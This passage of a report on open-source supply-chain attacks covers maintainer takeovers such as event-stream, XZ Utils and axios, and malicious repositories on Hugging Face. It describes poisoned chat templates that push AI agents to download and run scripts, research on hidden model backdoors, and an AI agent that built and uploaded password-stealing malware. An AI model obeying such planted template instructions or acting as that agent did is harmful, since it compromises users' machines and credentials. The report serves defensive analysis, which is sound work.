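This effect is limited because detectors mostly compare new names with popular ones. A model that nobody downloads adds one more name to check but no new target to protect. Ten thousand unused student models would therefore do less damage than one might expect from their number, unless their owners inflated the download counts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that inflated counts could put a malicious package on their list of trusted names.

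Paying for downloads could also reward imitation, because mistaken downloads count too. Someone who needs 10,000 downloads for an award could get some by choosing a name close to a famous model's, without adding any malware. Requiring a verified account and an examiner's approval of the name would remove most of that temptation.

Popularity metrics are a poor defence for users as well. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for supply-chain security, suggests that tools could show developers how many downloads and dependents a package has before they add it, but warns that tired or hurried people will misread these numbers. The numbers can also be fake. An imitation of an OpenAI release showed 244,000 downloads in May 2026, and that count was almost certainly fake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

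No published study appears to have tested whether rewarding releases makes imitations harder to find, but the tea protocol's rewards could be used to test this. Wyss, Davidson and De Carli worked on both the npm look-alike study and the later census of tea spam. They could apply the first study's name rules to their archived npm packages from before and after the rewards began. The number of look-alikes would almost certainly rise with the number of packages, so a better measure would be how long malicious ones stayed online before someone caught them.

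## Maintainer takeovers: what the case reports show

In a maintainer takeover, an attacker gains control of a real package and can reach everyone who already uses it, because many projects install new versions automatically. A package with a look-alike name reaches only people who choose it by mistake. Some attackers did useful work until the owner gave them the right to publish, and others stole an account that already had it. Rewards for contributions matter mostly in the first case, because a reward could help a stranger look reliable.

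### event-stream

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, in about 2011 and moved on to better tools of his own within a year. The package became popular only later, when a widely used build tool adopted it. By 2018 Tarr had 422 packages on npm and mostly ignored event-stream.

In early September 2018, a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed Dominic Tarr, the maintainer of event-stream, and offered to spend a few hours a week on the package. Tarr recalled in the Changelog podcast interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise* that nobody had offered to help before. He accepted at once and handed over publishing rights.

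According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), the newcomer then updated a dependency, added some usage examples and released a new version on 5 September. Four days later they added a small dependency called flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. A malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared on 5 October, and new installations of event-stream began to fetch it.

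The work right9ctrl had done looked like routine upkeep, but it spanned only a few days, so reputation can't have played much part in the handover. Nobody campaigned for Tarr to hand over the package. He was tired of telling strangers that he had no interest in their problems, and within weeks he gave up about 340 other packages, telling npm that he was doing it for his mental health.

The malicious code targeted one Bitcoin wallet, Copay, and did nothing elsewhere, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018). That made it hard to notice. On 29 October a developer reported an unexpected warning in another tool, and three weeks later another user traced the warning to an attack. npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared.

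Snyk counted 8 million downloads in that time, while CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* roughly estimates more than 12 million. Copay confirmed to npm that several of its versions had included the malicious code, although Tarr thought the attack had failed completely because the wallet wasn't fully released yet.

### XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool built into most Linux systems, took much longer. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs it from public emails and code changes:

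- **October 2021:** Someone using the name Jia Tan sends a first small patch to Lasse Collin, who maintains the project. More patches follow, and Collin starts accepting them in February.
- **April to June 2022:** Two other correspondents, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over. He mentions long-term mental health issues and reminds them that "this is an unpaid hobby project".
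- **Late June 2022:** Collin describes Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.
- **December 2022 to March 2023:** Jia Tan begins changing the code directly, and then publishes a release.
- **24 February 2024:** Jia Tan publishes a version with a hidden backdoor, which would let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in.
- **28 March 2024:** Andres Freund, a database developer who had been looking into slow logins, privately reports the backdoor. He makes it public the next day.

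By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems.

Anyone who checked Jia Tan's record in January 2024 would have found more than two years of patches, tests and releases. The early patches still look sound. Swierzy and colleagues considered a long history the hardest sign to fake, but this attacker had a real one because they had done the work.

Checking identities might have raised more doubts. Many of the email addresses behind the pressure campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases, so Kumar and Ens were probably Sybil accounts. People usually use such accounts to make something look popular, but these made Collin's project look neglected.

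### Stolen accounts

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can tamper with a package without first contributing patches for two years. On 8 September 2025, attackers tricked a trusted npm maintainer into giving up his credentials and tampered with 18 packages, including chalk and debug, which developers use to colour text and print diagnostic messages. Together, the 18 packages are downloaded about two billion times a week, according to AWS's *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm*. The malicious versions were available for a couple of hours, and the security company Wiz estimated that they affected roughly one in ten cloud environments in that time.

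The Shai-Hulud worm followed a week later. Unlike the tea spam, it spread by itself, stealing a developer's credentials and using them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. It reached more than 180 packages within 24 hours, and AWS recorded a second wave in November.

In March 2026 attackers took over axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account of the attack. For about two weeks the attackers posed as a real company, with a convincing online workspace and a video meeting, until the maintainer installed what looked like a missing software component, which gave them control of his computer.

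The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 on 31 March, and outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes. When people reported it on the project's page, the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. A second maintainer drew attention to the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes the chalk, debug and axios attacks to one group that steals money. AWS has medium confidence in this attribution, based on similar techniques and infrastructure. Others had already linked the axios attack to the group, but the link to chalk and debug was new.

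### Attacks on AI tools

LiteLLM, which lets an application use many companies' AI models through one interface, suffered two attacks in 2026. In March, a group known as TeamPCP broke into Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process. The group then used a PyPI token stolen in that attack to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, according to HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

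Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces the project's notice about this. Datadog's *axios npm supply chain compromise* concludes that the axios attack a week later was probably unrelated, so at least two groups seem to have been hijacking popular packages that month.

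The October attack began in May, when the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. An attacker eventually used the key to take control of all the project's GitHub repositories. The malicious release stayed on PyPI for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. Some of these may have come from security scanners and mirror sites, so the number of victims is probably lower. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud logins to see which AI models they could use.

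In November, attackers hijacked Agent Framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. They published two malicious releases in 33 minutes, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

The malware in these attacks collected credentials. If those include an access token for a model hub, an attack on an ordinary code package could also lead to a tampered model.

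The harm from a takeover depends heavily on the package's popularity. On 9 November an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of bee-js, a little-used npm package for decentralised storage. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) cites an estimate of about ten downloads, including those by security scanners.

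| Takeover | How the attacker got in | Time from malicious release to removal | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Offered to help | 52 days | 8 to 12 million downloads of the malicious code |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Contributed for over two years | 33 days | Test versions of Debian and Fedora |
| chalk, debug and others, 2025 | Tricked a maintainer | About 2 hours | Packages with 2 billion downloads a week |
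| axios, March 2026 | Tricked a maintainer | Just under 3 hours | A package with 100 million downloads a week |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Used an exposed key | About 2 hours | 49,000 downloads of the malicious version |
| bee-js, November 2026 | Used stolen release credentials | 75 minutes | About 10 downloads of the malicious version |

The thefts ended much sooner, probably because the real maintainers were still around to object. Tarr no longer had access to event-stream, and the XZ attacker was one of the people who received the bug reports.

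But removing a package doesn't end the harm. In May 2026 an attack on TanStack, a family of web-development packages, also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Malicious code ran on Grafana's machines on 11 May and leaked credentials. The company replaced credentials that day but missed at least one, and on 14 May intruders began copying its code, according to Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. Grafana confirmed the break-in on 16 May, after receiving a ransom demand.

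### Two-factor login and trusted publishing

The registries have mostly responded by making accounts harder to steal. PyPI has required two-factor login for every account since January 2024. Users must give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in.

Trusted publishing lets a registry accept new versions directly from a project's automated build system, which identifies itself with a credential that expires within minutes, so maintainers don't have to store a long-lasting token that someone could steal. After the attacks of September 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, announced that it would require two-factor login for publishing by hand, shorten the life of tokens and move more projects to trusted publishing. Developers still have to turn on some of npm's protections themselves, as Aleinikov (2026) notes in *npm Supply Chain Attack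 Mitigation That Actually Works*.

These measures would stop many thieves who have only a password or an old token, but they do much less against someone who controls a maintainer's computer. The axios attacker worked through the maintainer's logged-in sessions, so neither two-factor login nor trusted publishing helped, according to daily.dev's *Axios maintainer confirms social engineering attack*.

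Trusted publishing also moves the risk to whoever controls the source code. In August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of one maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library. They added malicious files and made a release, which the project's own build system published. The resulting worm, ChainDrop, reached more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installations a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026).

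The malicious keyv releases carried valid provenance records. These correctly showed that the project's build system had made the files, but couldn't reveal that an intruder had supplied the code. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten more malicious versions with valid records later that month, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI TanStack incident*, the TanStack attacker used the project's trusted release process to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices, among others.

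Requiring a second person to approve each release should help, but only if the attacker can't also act as that person. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used stolen tokens to both submit and approve the malicious release, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

### Takeovers that nobody has found

People can only report the attacks they discover, and several of these discoveries depended on luck. Snyk believes the event-stream attack would probably have lasted much longer without the stray warning. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because a bug in the malware crashed users' machines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, so more carefully written malware might have stayed hidden.

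Some attacks stay hidden for a long time. While investigating the axios attackers in 2026, AWS discovered that they had tampered with a little-used package called typo-crypto in March 2025. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023, more than three years before the report. That campaign did not involve takeovers, but it shows how long malware can survive on a registry that many companies scan.

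The table above therefore can't show how quickly people discover takeovers in general. Any attack that began in 2023 and is still running would be missing from it.

Discovered cases are also a poor guide to which method is more common. Suppose there were 100 account thefts and 10 patient takeovers, and people noticed 90 of the thefts but only 2 of the patient takeovers. Thefts would appear 45 times as common as patient takeovers, when they were actually 10 times as common. Patient attackers are probably harder to notice, because they have a legitimate reason to change the code and can answer questions about it.

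Even a discovered attack may never become widely known. Tarr had removed his access to event-stream shortly after the handover, so he couldn't delete the malicious version when someone reported it. He told Changelog that if he had kept his access, he would have deleted that version and the story would probably never have made the news. Small projects may have dealt with similar incidents in discussion threads that no researcher has read.

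Successful handovers attract even less attention. Tarr had shared publishing rights with other people before, as many npm developers did. Nobody knows how many owners have handed a package to a stranger who then maintained it well, so two famous failures can't show how risky a handover is.

### Would rewards help a patient attacker?

If a national programme had named Jia Tan an outstanding contributor in 2023, the award would have been deserved on the evidence available then. It would also have given other projects a reason to trust Jia Tan without examining the work. This risk remains even if expert judges, rather than download counts, determine who receives awards, because credit for past work can't guarantee a contributor's intentions.

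Rewards could also help attackers fund long takeover attempts. Jia Tan apparently worked for more than two years before publishing the backdoor, and a scheme that rewarded accepted patches would have paid for some of that work. The money would matter little to a government or a rich criminal group but might matter to someone working alone.

On a model hub, outsiders seldom submit changes to someone else's finished model, so a patient attacker would probably build up their own account instead. AWS has seen attackers do this with packages, publishing something useful and maintaining it for weeks or months. On a hub, an attacker could publish sound converted copies of popular models for a year before uploading a harmful one, and would meanwhile collect any reward based on downloads.

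These dangers are plausible, but none of the case reports shows a reward scheme contributing to a takeover. The attacker who took over event-stream only had to send an email and offer a few hours of work a week. Jia Tan gained Collin's trust by submitting ordinary patches, with help from accounts whose owners were probably fictitious. Both attacks succeeded without a certificate, though one might have made either attack slightly easier.

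An attacker who steals a maintainer's account doesn't need a contribution record. AWS argues that the XZ, chalk, debug and axios attackers all treated legitimacy as something to use once, but only Jia Tan, the XZ attacker, had built it up. The others used their victims' legitimacy. The axios maintainer's description of the attack mentions no code from the people who deceived him, so a contribution record would have been irrelevant.

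Collin knew Jia Tan only by name and email address, so a scheme that checks identities could even discourage some patient attackers. A well-funded attacker, though, might enrol a real student at a university.

More contributors might also have given Tarr a choice. He accepted the only offer he had received. With five offers, he could have asked two people to share the work and check each other's releases, but he would still have had no reliable way to spot the attacker.

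### Would pay have prevented the handovers?

Tarr, posting as dominictarr (2018) in *statement on event-stream compromise*, wrote that once the fun is gone, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". He suggested either paying maintainers or having the people who depend on a package help maintain it, and preferred the second. When interviewers asked whether he would have stayed on for a fair fee, he said yes, but added that payment was not his first choice.

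Tidelift's *event-stream 100 million downloads unmaintained hacked* suggests that pay might have kept Tarr involved or attracted someone else to take over. Tidelift has an interest in this claim because it sells paid maintenance, but Tarr's answer supports it. Collin's case is less clear, because money alone wouldn't have cured his health problems, though it might have paid for some help.

Tarr considered event-stream finished and hadn't added a feature in five years, so a reward for each new release would not have helped him. A flat fee for answering reports and keeping the package secure would have paid for the work he found tiresome.

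Paying maintainers would do less to prevent account theft. Attackers have hijacked packages from Microsoft, which has plenty of money, and from LiteLLM, which is run by a company. Paid staff can still lose a key or be fooled by a convincing video call.

Funding may be best spent on a trustworthy second maintainer. At axios, a colleague with his own account raised the alarm while the attacker was deleting reports. But a second maintainer can also be the attacker, as happened at XZ. A funder could reduce that risk by employing someone whose identity and references it has checked, so that an exhausted volunteer doesn't have to judge a stranger alone.

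## Malicious models found on Hugging Face

In May 2026, somebody on Hugging Face created the appearance of trust in less than a day, whereas the attacker behind the XZ backdoor took more than two years to earn one project's trust.

The repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. Its owner had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added instructions to run a program that came with the files. On Windows, the program stole browser passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. In under 18 hours the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending page, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, identified the malware on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed the repository.

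HiddenLayer judged that the figures were almost certainly inflated. The best evidence is the likes, because Hugging Face shows which accounts gave them. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made up of a first name, a last name and some digits, and another 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and some digits. Real people choose such names too, and HiddenLayer doesn't say how common they are on the site, but it is hard to believe that 98.5% of the accounts liking a genuine project would have them.

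The suspicious accounts also led to the discovery of more malware. Some of them followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malicious program on 24 April. The repositories' names suggested models from DeepSeek and other well-known developers. One server used in the attack may also be linked to an earlier look-alike campaign on npm, so the same people may be working on both sites.

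There is no public list of who downloaded the repository, but the total is implausible by itself. It averages nearly four downloads a second for an unofficial copy of something OpenAI offered directly. At that rate, the repository would have taken about 45 minutes to pass the 10,000-download threshold in Shanghai's 2025 call for open models.

There is no evidence that the owner of Open-OSS wanted an award. Stealing passwords was a sufficient motive, and the trending page shows a repository to people who weren't looking for it. A reward for downloads could still help future attackers. A sudden jump of 200,000 downloads is currently a good reason to inspect an unfamiliar repository, but it would be a much weaker one if hundreds of harmless uploaders were inflating their own counts to win the reward.

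### Downloads are not victims

HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people the malware infected, and the download count can't fill the gap. Suppose a repository shows 1,000 downloads. The owner's own script might account for 900 of them, and security scanners and mirror sites for another 50. Of the 50 people left, 20 might never run the added program, and 10 might run it on a Mac, where this particular malware did nothing. That leaves 20 victims. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions for Open-OSS.)

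Headlines often present downloads as victims. Düzgün, whose November 2026 scan found five malicious models, put "2400+ Victims" in the title of the report. In the text, Düzgün gives the figure as 2,428 downloads and explains that the number of affected users could be lower because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

A download count can also be too low. One employee may download a model and copy it to twenty company servers, or someone may publish the same file on another site. One of the five malicious models was also available through Ollama, a popular tool for running models at home, where it had another 173 downloads.

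### Fake test models that mined cryptocurrency

The best evidence of actual victims comes from a campaign with traceable payments. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September 2026, and its repositories imitated small test versions of Qwen2, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers use such models to check that a server works before loading a bigger one, so the disguise was well suited to reaching people with powerful graphics cards.

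The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, nearly 90% of the campaign's total of just over 32,000. It contained no model, but if a user allowed it to run its own code, it installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The user would soon have noticed that there was no model, but by then the program was already running. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the user's machine.

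Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably all in one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. So there were real victims, though probably far fewer than 32,000. The wallet received about 16 cents per download, which suggests that few downloads led to a lasting infection. This figure is only a rough guide, since the attacker may have had other wallets, and remote access to a company's server could be worth more than anything mined on it.

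Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but new accounts are free, and another 19 repositories appeared within days. A copy of the main fake was still online under a different account when Antipov's article came out on 31 October.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier fake, from March, which also had no real model and gave an attacker control of the victim's computer. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before its discovery. That is far fewer than 28,412, but an attacker who wants access to a few valuable servers may not need more.

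### An AI agent that leaked its own passwords

On 24 November 2026 a new account published what looked like a customised version of Meta's Llama. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine used for the upload and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face.

The leak revealed that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent designed to attack computer systems and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The security company JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware itself, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Nobody has identified the person directing it.

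Five hours after the first upload, the same account uploaded a second fake under a new name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from anyone else, so there is no known victim.

Only two of the 13 repositories posed as models. Nine were experiments, and the other two were for storing stolen data. Counting all 13 as malicious models would overstate the number of lures more than sixfold.

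The attack was clumsy, but the agent tried again within hours, and it could presumably have made hundreds of uploads as easily as 13. Honest contributors can also use agents to make many uploads quickly, so a burst of uploads from a new account may soon stop looking odd.

An AI agent system also broke into part of Hugging Face's own infrastructure in July 2026, but the company reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

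### How common are malicious models?

Individual cases can't show how much of the hub is dangerous. Several teams have searched all or most of it, with very different results:

| Search | What it looked for | Searched | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious code in model files | 705,991 models | 91 malicious models |
| Protect AI, as of May 2026 | Unsafe or suspicious features | More than 4 million models | 51,700 models with at least one |
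| Düzgün, November 2026 | Poisoned chat templates and hidden programs | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious repositories |

Protect AI's figure, which The Next Web (2026) reported, is by far the largest, but it is a count of warnings. The company, which scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in the 51,700 models. A suspicious feature may be harmless. Zhao and colleagues filtered models and datasets for risky operations and got 4,639 hits. Of these, 4,231 were uses of one routine Python function, and on closer inspection none of those uses was malicious.

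Protect AI's count of 4 million models is also higher than the total number of public repositories on the site in November, so it probably includes several versions of the same model, or models that people have since deleted. Dividing 51,700 by 4 million would not give a meaningful infection rate.

Zhao and colleagues' 91 models are closer to what most people mean by malicious, because experienced researchers reviewed the code by hand. They were about one in 7,800 of the models searched. Some were demonstrations by other researchers that did no direct harm. Such demonstrations can be hard to tell from real attacks. One account had published ten models labelled "for research use", with a warning not to download them, but their code connected to outside servers and would have let someone control the user's computer from there. JFrog had the same difficulty in 2024, when its own search flagged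 around 100 models. It acknowledged that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

The oldest malicious upload that Zhao and colleagues found dated from March 2022, and the largest shares came from the first two quarters of 2024. They took this as a sign that attacks were increasing, which may well have been true, but the evidence is weak. Far more people were uploading models by 2024, so the number of malicious ones could have grown even if the proportion stayed the same. The search also covered only uploads that were still on the site. People had had two years to notice a malicious model from 2022 and get it removed, but only a few weeks for one from June 2024.

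### The November 2026 scan

Düzgün's scan looked for programs hidden inside GGUF files and for poisoned chat templates. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. A chat template is a short set of rules, supplied with a model, for arranging a conversation before the model reads it. A poisoned template adds instructions that the user never sees. The scan checked 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026). A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program that lets an attacker control a computer.

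All five malicious repositories came from two accounts. The first, Mir2k, published two "uncensored" models, which are models altered to refuse fewer requests. Companies seldom release these, so people who want one are used to downloading it from strangers. Verified accounts would not help much, because there is usually no official version to compare with.

Both models contained a hidden trojan when Mir2k uploaded them, but their templates were clean. On 26 November the account changed the templates so that each model would prompt the user to run a command that started the trojan. Someone who tested a model on 25 November would have seen normal behaviour, but would have been at risk after updating. The event-stream attacker had also published something harmless first.

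Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release soon. Whoever ran the account probably wanted these repositories to be among the first search results on release day.

The second account, timdedid, published the same model under three names. Its template tried to make AI agents download and run a script. So the five repositories contained only three different models. They had these downloads by 27 November:

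| Repositories | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Mir2k's first model | 1,488 |
| Mir2k's second model | 458 |
| timdedid's three copies | 482 |

According to ThreatRoundup, loading any of these models did no harm by itself. A user had to run the command the model suggested, or had to have given an AI agent permission to run commands. Many people do both, so this is a weak safeguard, but it is another reason why 2,428 downloads probably led to far fewer than that many infected computers. Many of Mir2k's downloads may also date from before the account's owner changed the templates.

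By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen (2026) checked this in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* and found that the copy on Ollama was still available. Its digital fingerprint matched the malicious file's, so the two files were identical. Hugging Face can remove a model from its own site, but not from other sites or the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

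### What the scan would miss

The five repositories are about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files, the only ones in which the scan could have found a concealed program of this kind. The rate across all 3,273,389 repositories is lower, about one in 655,000, because most of them have no GGUF files.

A search for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files would probably miss ordinary malware in a separate file beside the model, which is what both Open-OSS and the Qwen2 fakes used. The scan also took place on a single day, so it could not have included Open-OSS, which Hugging Face had removed in May, or the AI agent's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days before the scan. A one-day scan can find only attacks that are still online, so it understates the number of attempts when the hub removes them quickly.

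Even the number of poisoned templates is uncertain. *Canary*, an undated audit, reports 24 malicious templates in about 185,000 GGUF models, roughly six times the rate in Düzgün's scan. The audit may predate Hugging Face's removal of some of them. It may also define "malicious" more broadly, since it includes templates that only suppress content or respond differently to certain words. Without a list of the 24 to compare with Düzgün's five, the higher figure suggests only that the lower one may be incomplete.

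None of these searches covered Spaces, the small web applications that people host on Hugging Face. In December 2026, *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that attackers had used 3,501 Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories to promote fake cheats for computer games. One installer contained a program that steals passwords. By comparison, the 2026 reports on malicious models describe a few dozen repositories altogether. Many attackers apparently have no interest in AI and use the hub to advertise for free on a website that people trust.

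### No confirmed learned backdoor in these cases

Open-OSS, the fake Qwen2 models and the AI agent's uploads were all malicious code in a model repository. They used a model's name to get a program onto somebody's computer, a trick that would also work with a fake video player. Several did not include a working model.

The models from Düzgün's scan are slightly different. Like a learned backdoor, a poisoned template can make a model misbehave only when it receives a particular input. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes laboratory tests of such templates on eighteen models from seven families. But a poisoned template doesn't change the model's parameters, so a user can remove the problem by replacing the template with the original developer's. Templates are also readable, unlike parameters, which is why one person could scan more than half a million of them.

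None of these reports describes a learned backdoor in a model that the public was using. This is little evidence that none exist, because none of the searches could have found one. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates the danger in an experiment on three popular language models. Researchers made versions that seemed harmless until someone converted them to GGUF, after which they wrote insecure code far more often.

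Confirming a real case would also be harder than confirming malware. A language model has no innocent reason to come with a password stealer, so finding one is enough to show malicious intent. But if a coding model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company, somebody may have planted that behaviour, or the model may have learned it from bad examples that happened to mention the company. An investigator who found the trigger would still have to show that it was deliberate, perhaps without access to the training data.

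Attackers may also have had little need for learned backdoors so far, because they can profit immediately from stealing passwords or mining cryptocurrency. A backdoored model is useful to an attacker only if a developer adopts it, builds something valuable with it and lets the attacker supply the right input. An ordinary thief has little reason to wait for all that, but the method might suit a government that wants access to one particular organisation and can be patient. Such a government would also have good reason to keep its repository off the trending page.

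For reward schemes, the more immediate danger is probably careless copying. A student who has never written malware could take a GGUF file from an unknown account, rename it and submit it for credit. If the file had a poisoned template, her copy would have it too, and it would appear under her real name and university.

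## How people choose models and how altered copies spread

A student who unknowingly submits a poisoned model does little damage if only her examiner opens it. The danger grows if a developer builds a product on it or an account with a large following republishes it.

### What engineers look at

In 2023, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* reported interviews with 12 people who worked with models from the hub. They described similar routines, in which they searched the hub for models suited to the task, fine-tuned and tested a few, and deployed the one that did best. Most used popularity to narrow the choice and took it as a sign that the community trusted a model. One called a model with many downloads "a good start point to try". Many preferred models from companies such as Google and Meta, whose training data they believed to be clean.

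Eleven of the 12 had come across missing or contradictory documentation, but only three mentioned security or privacy risks. Their own tests would catch a weak model but probably not a backdoored one.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited all twelve people from the hub's most prolific uploaders, one of whom had published 2,500 models. Beginners may well rely on download counts even more than they do. Similar advice still appears in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), which treats high downloads as a strong indication that people use and trust a model, though it also recommends looking at likes and test results.

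### Popular models are only slightly better

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested whether a model's popularity is a good guide to its quality. They took the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 models that classify sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and ran them on tweets, product reviews and financial news. The more popular models did slightly better, with a rank correlation between downloads and performance of at most 0.27 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, the more popular ones did slightly worse on easy examples and slightly better on hard ones.

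The true correlation between downloads and accuracy may be somewhat stronger. The top 100 models had over 99.99% of all downloads, so the other 400 in the test differed by very few downloads. Their order was probably close to random, which would weaken any measured correlation. But even a much stronger correlation would not mean that popular models are safe, because a backdoored model can be accurate.

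Documentation is also an unreliable guide. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 88% of uploaders overstated their model's performance, and only about 15% of the 500 models had cards that disclosed the training data.

However, popular models tend to have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular 80%. The popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. Given one model from each group, a program using 31 such features could identify the more downloaded one about 86% of the time.

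This doesn't prove that a better card brings more users, since well-known developers may attract users anyway and have staff to write documentation. Requiring a good card for a reward would still help honest uploaders explain their work, but it would be a weak defence against dishonest ones, who can copy a card in seconds, as the owner of the fake OpenAI repository did.

### How companies choose

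Large companies may rely less on popularity, because they can afford to run their own tests. The food delivery company DoorDash gave some of its simpler AI work to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. DoorDash's research lab reported that Kimi performed better than the models it had used before and cost less, according to Quartz (2026). Airbnb's chief executive said the company used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", as quoted in an April letter to him from the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026).

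Those two US congressional committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen want to keep such models out of federal contract work, so their warnings are part of a political argument, but many of the details come from the companies themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises them:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
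- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

A developer's nationality is not evidence of tampering, and these cases would raise the same questions if the original models were French. Until the outsider identified the Moonshot model, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think that a backdoor found in it concerned them. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing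 its origin.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so sales figures would miss their use of Chinese models. Download figures are not much better, partly because one download can serve a whole company. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees put Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading hub. Longpre and colleagues had put the share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025. Use of Chinese models has probably grown, but the two figures may not be comparable, because Longpre and colleagues counted only recent models and their figure appears to credit a converted copy of Qwen to whoever converted it.

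### A few models get most of the downloads

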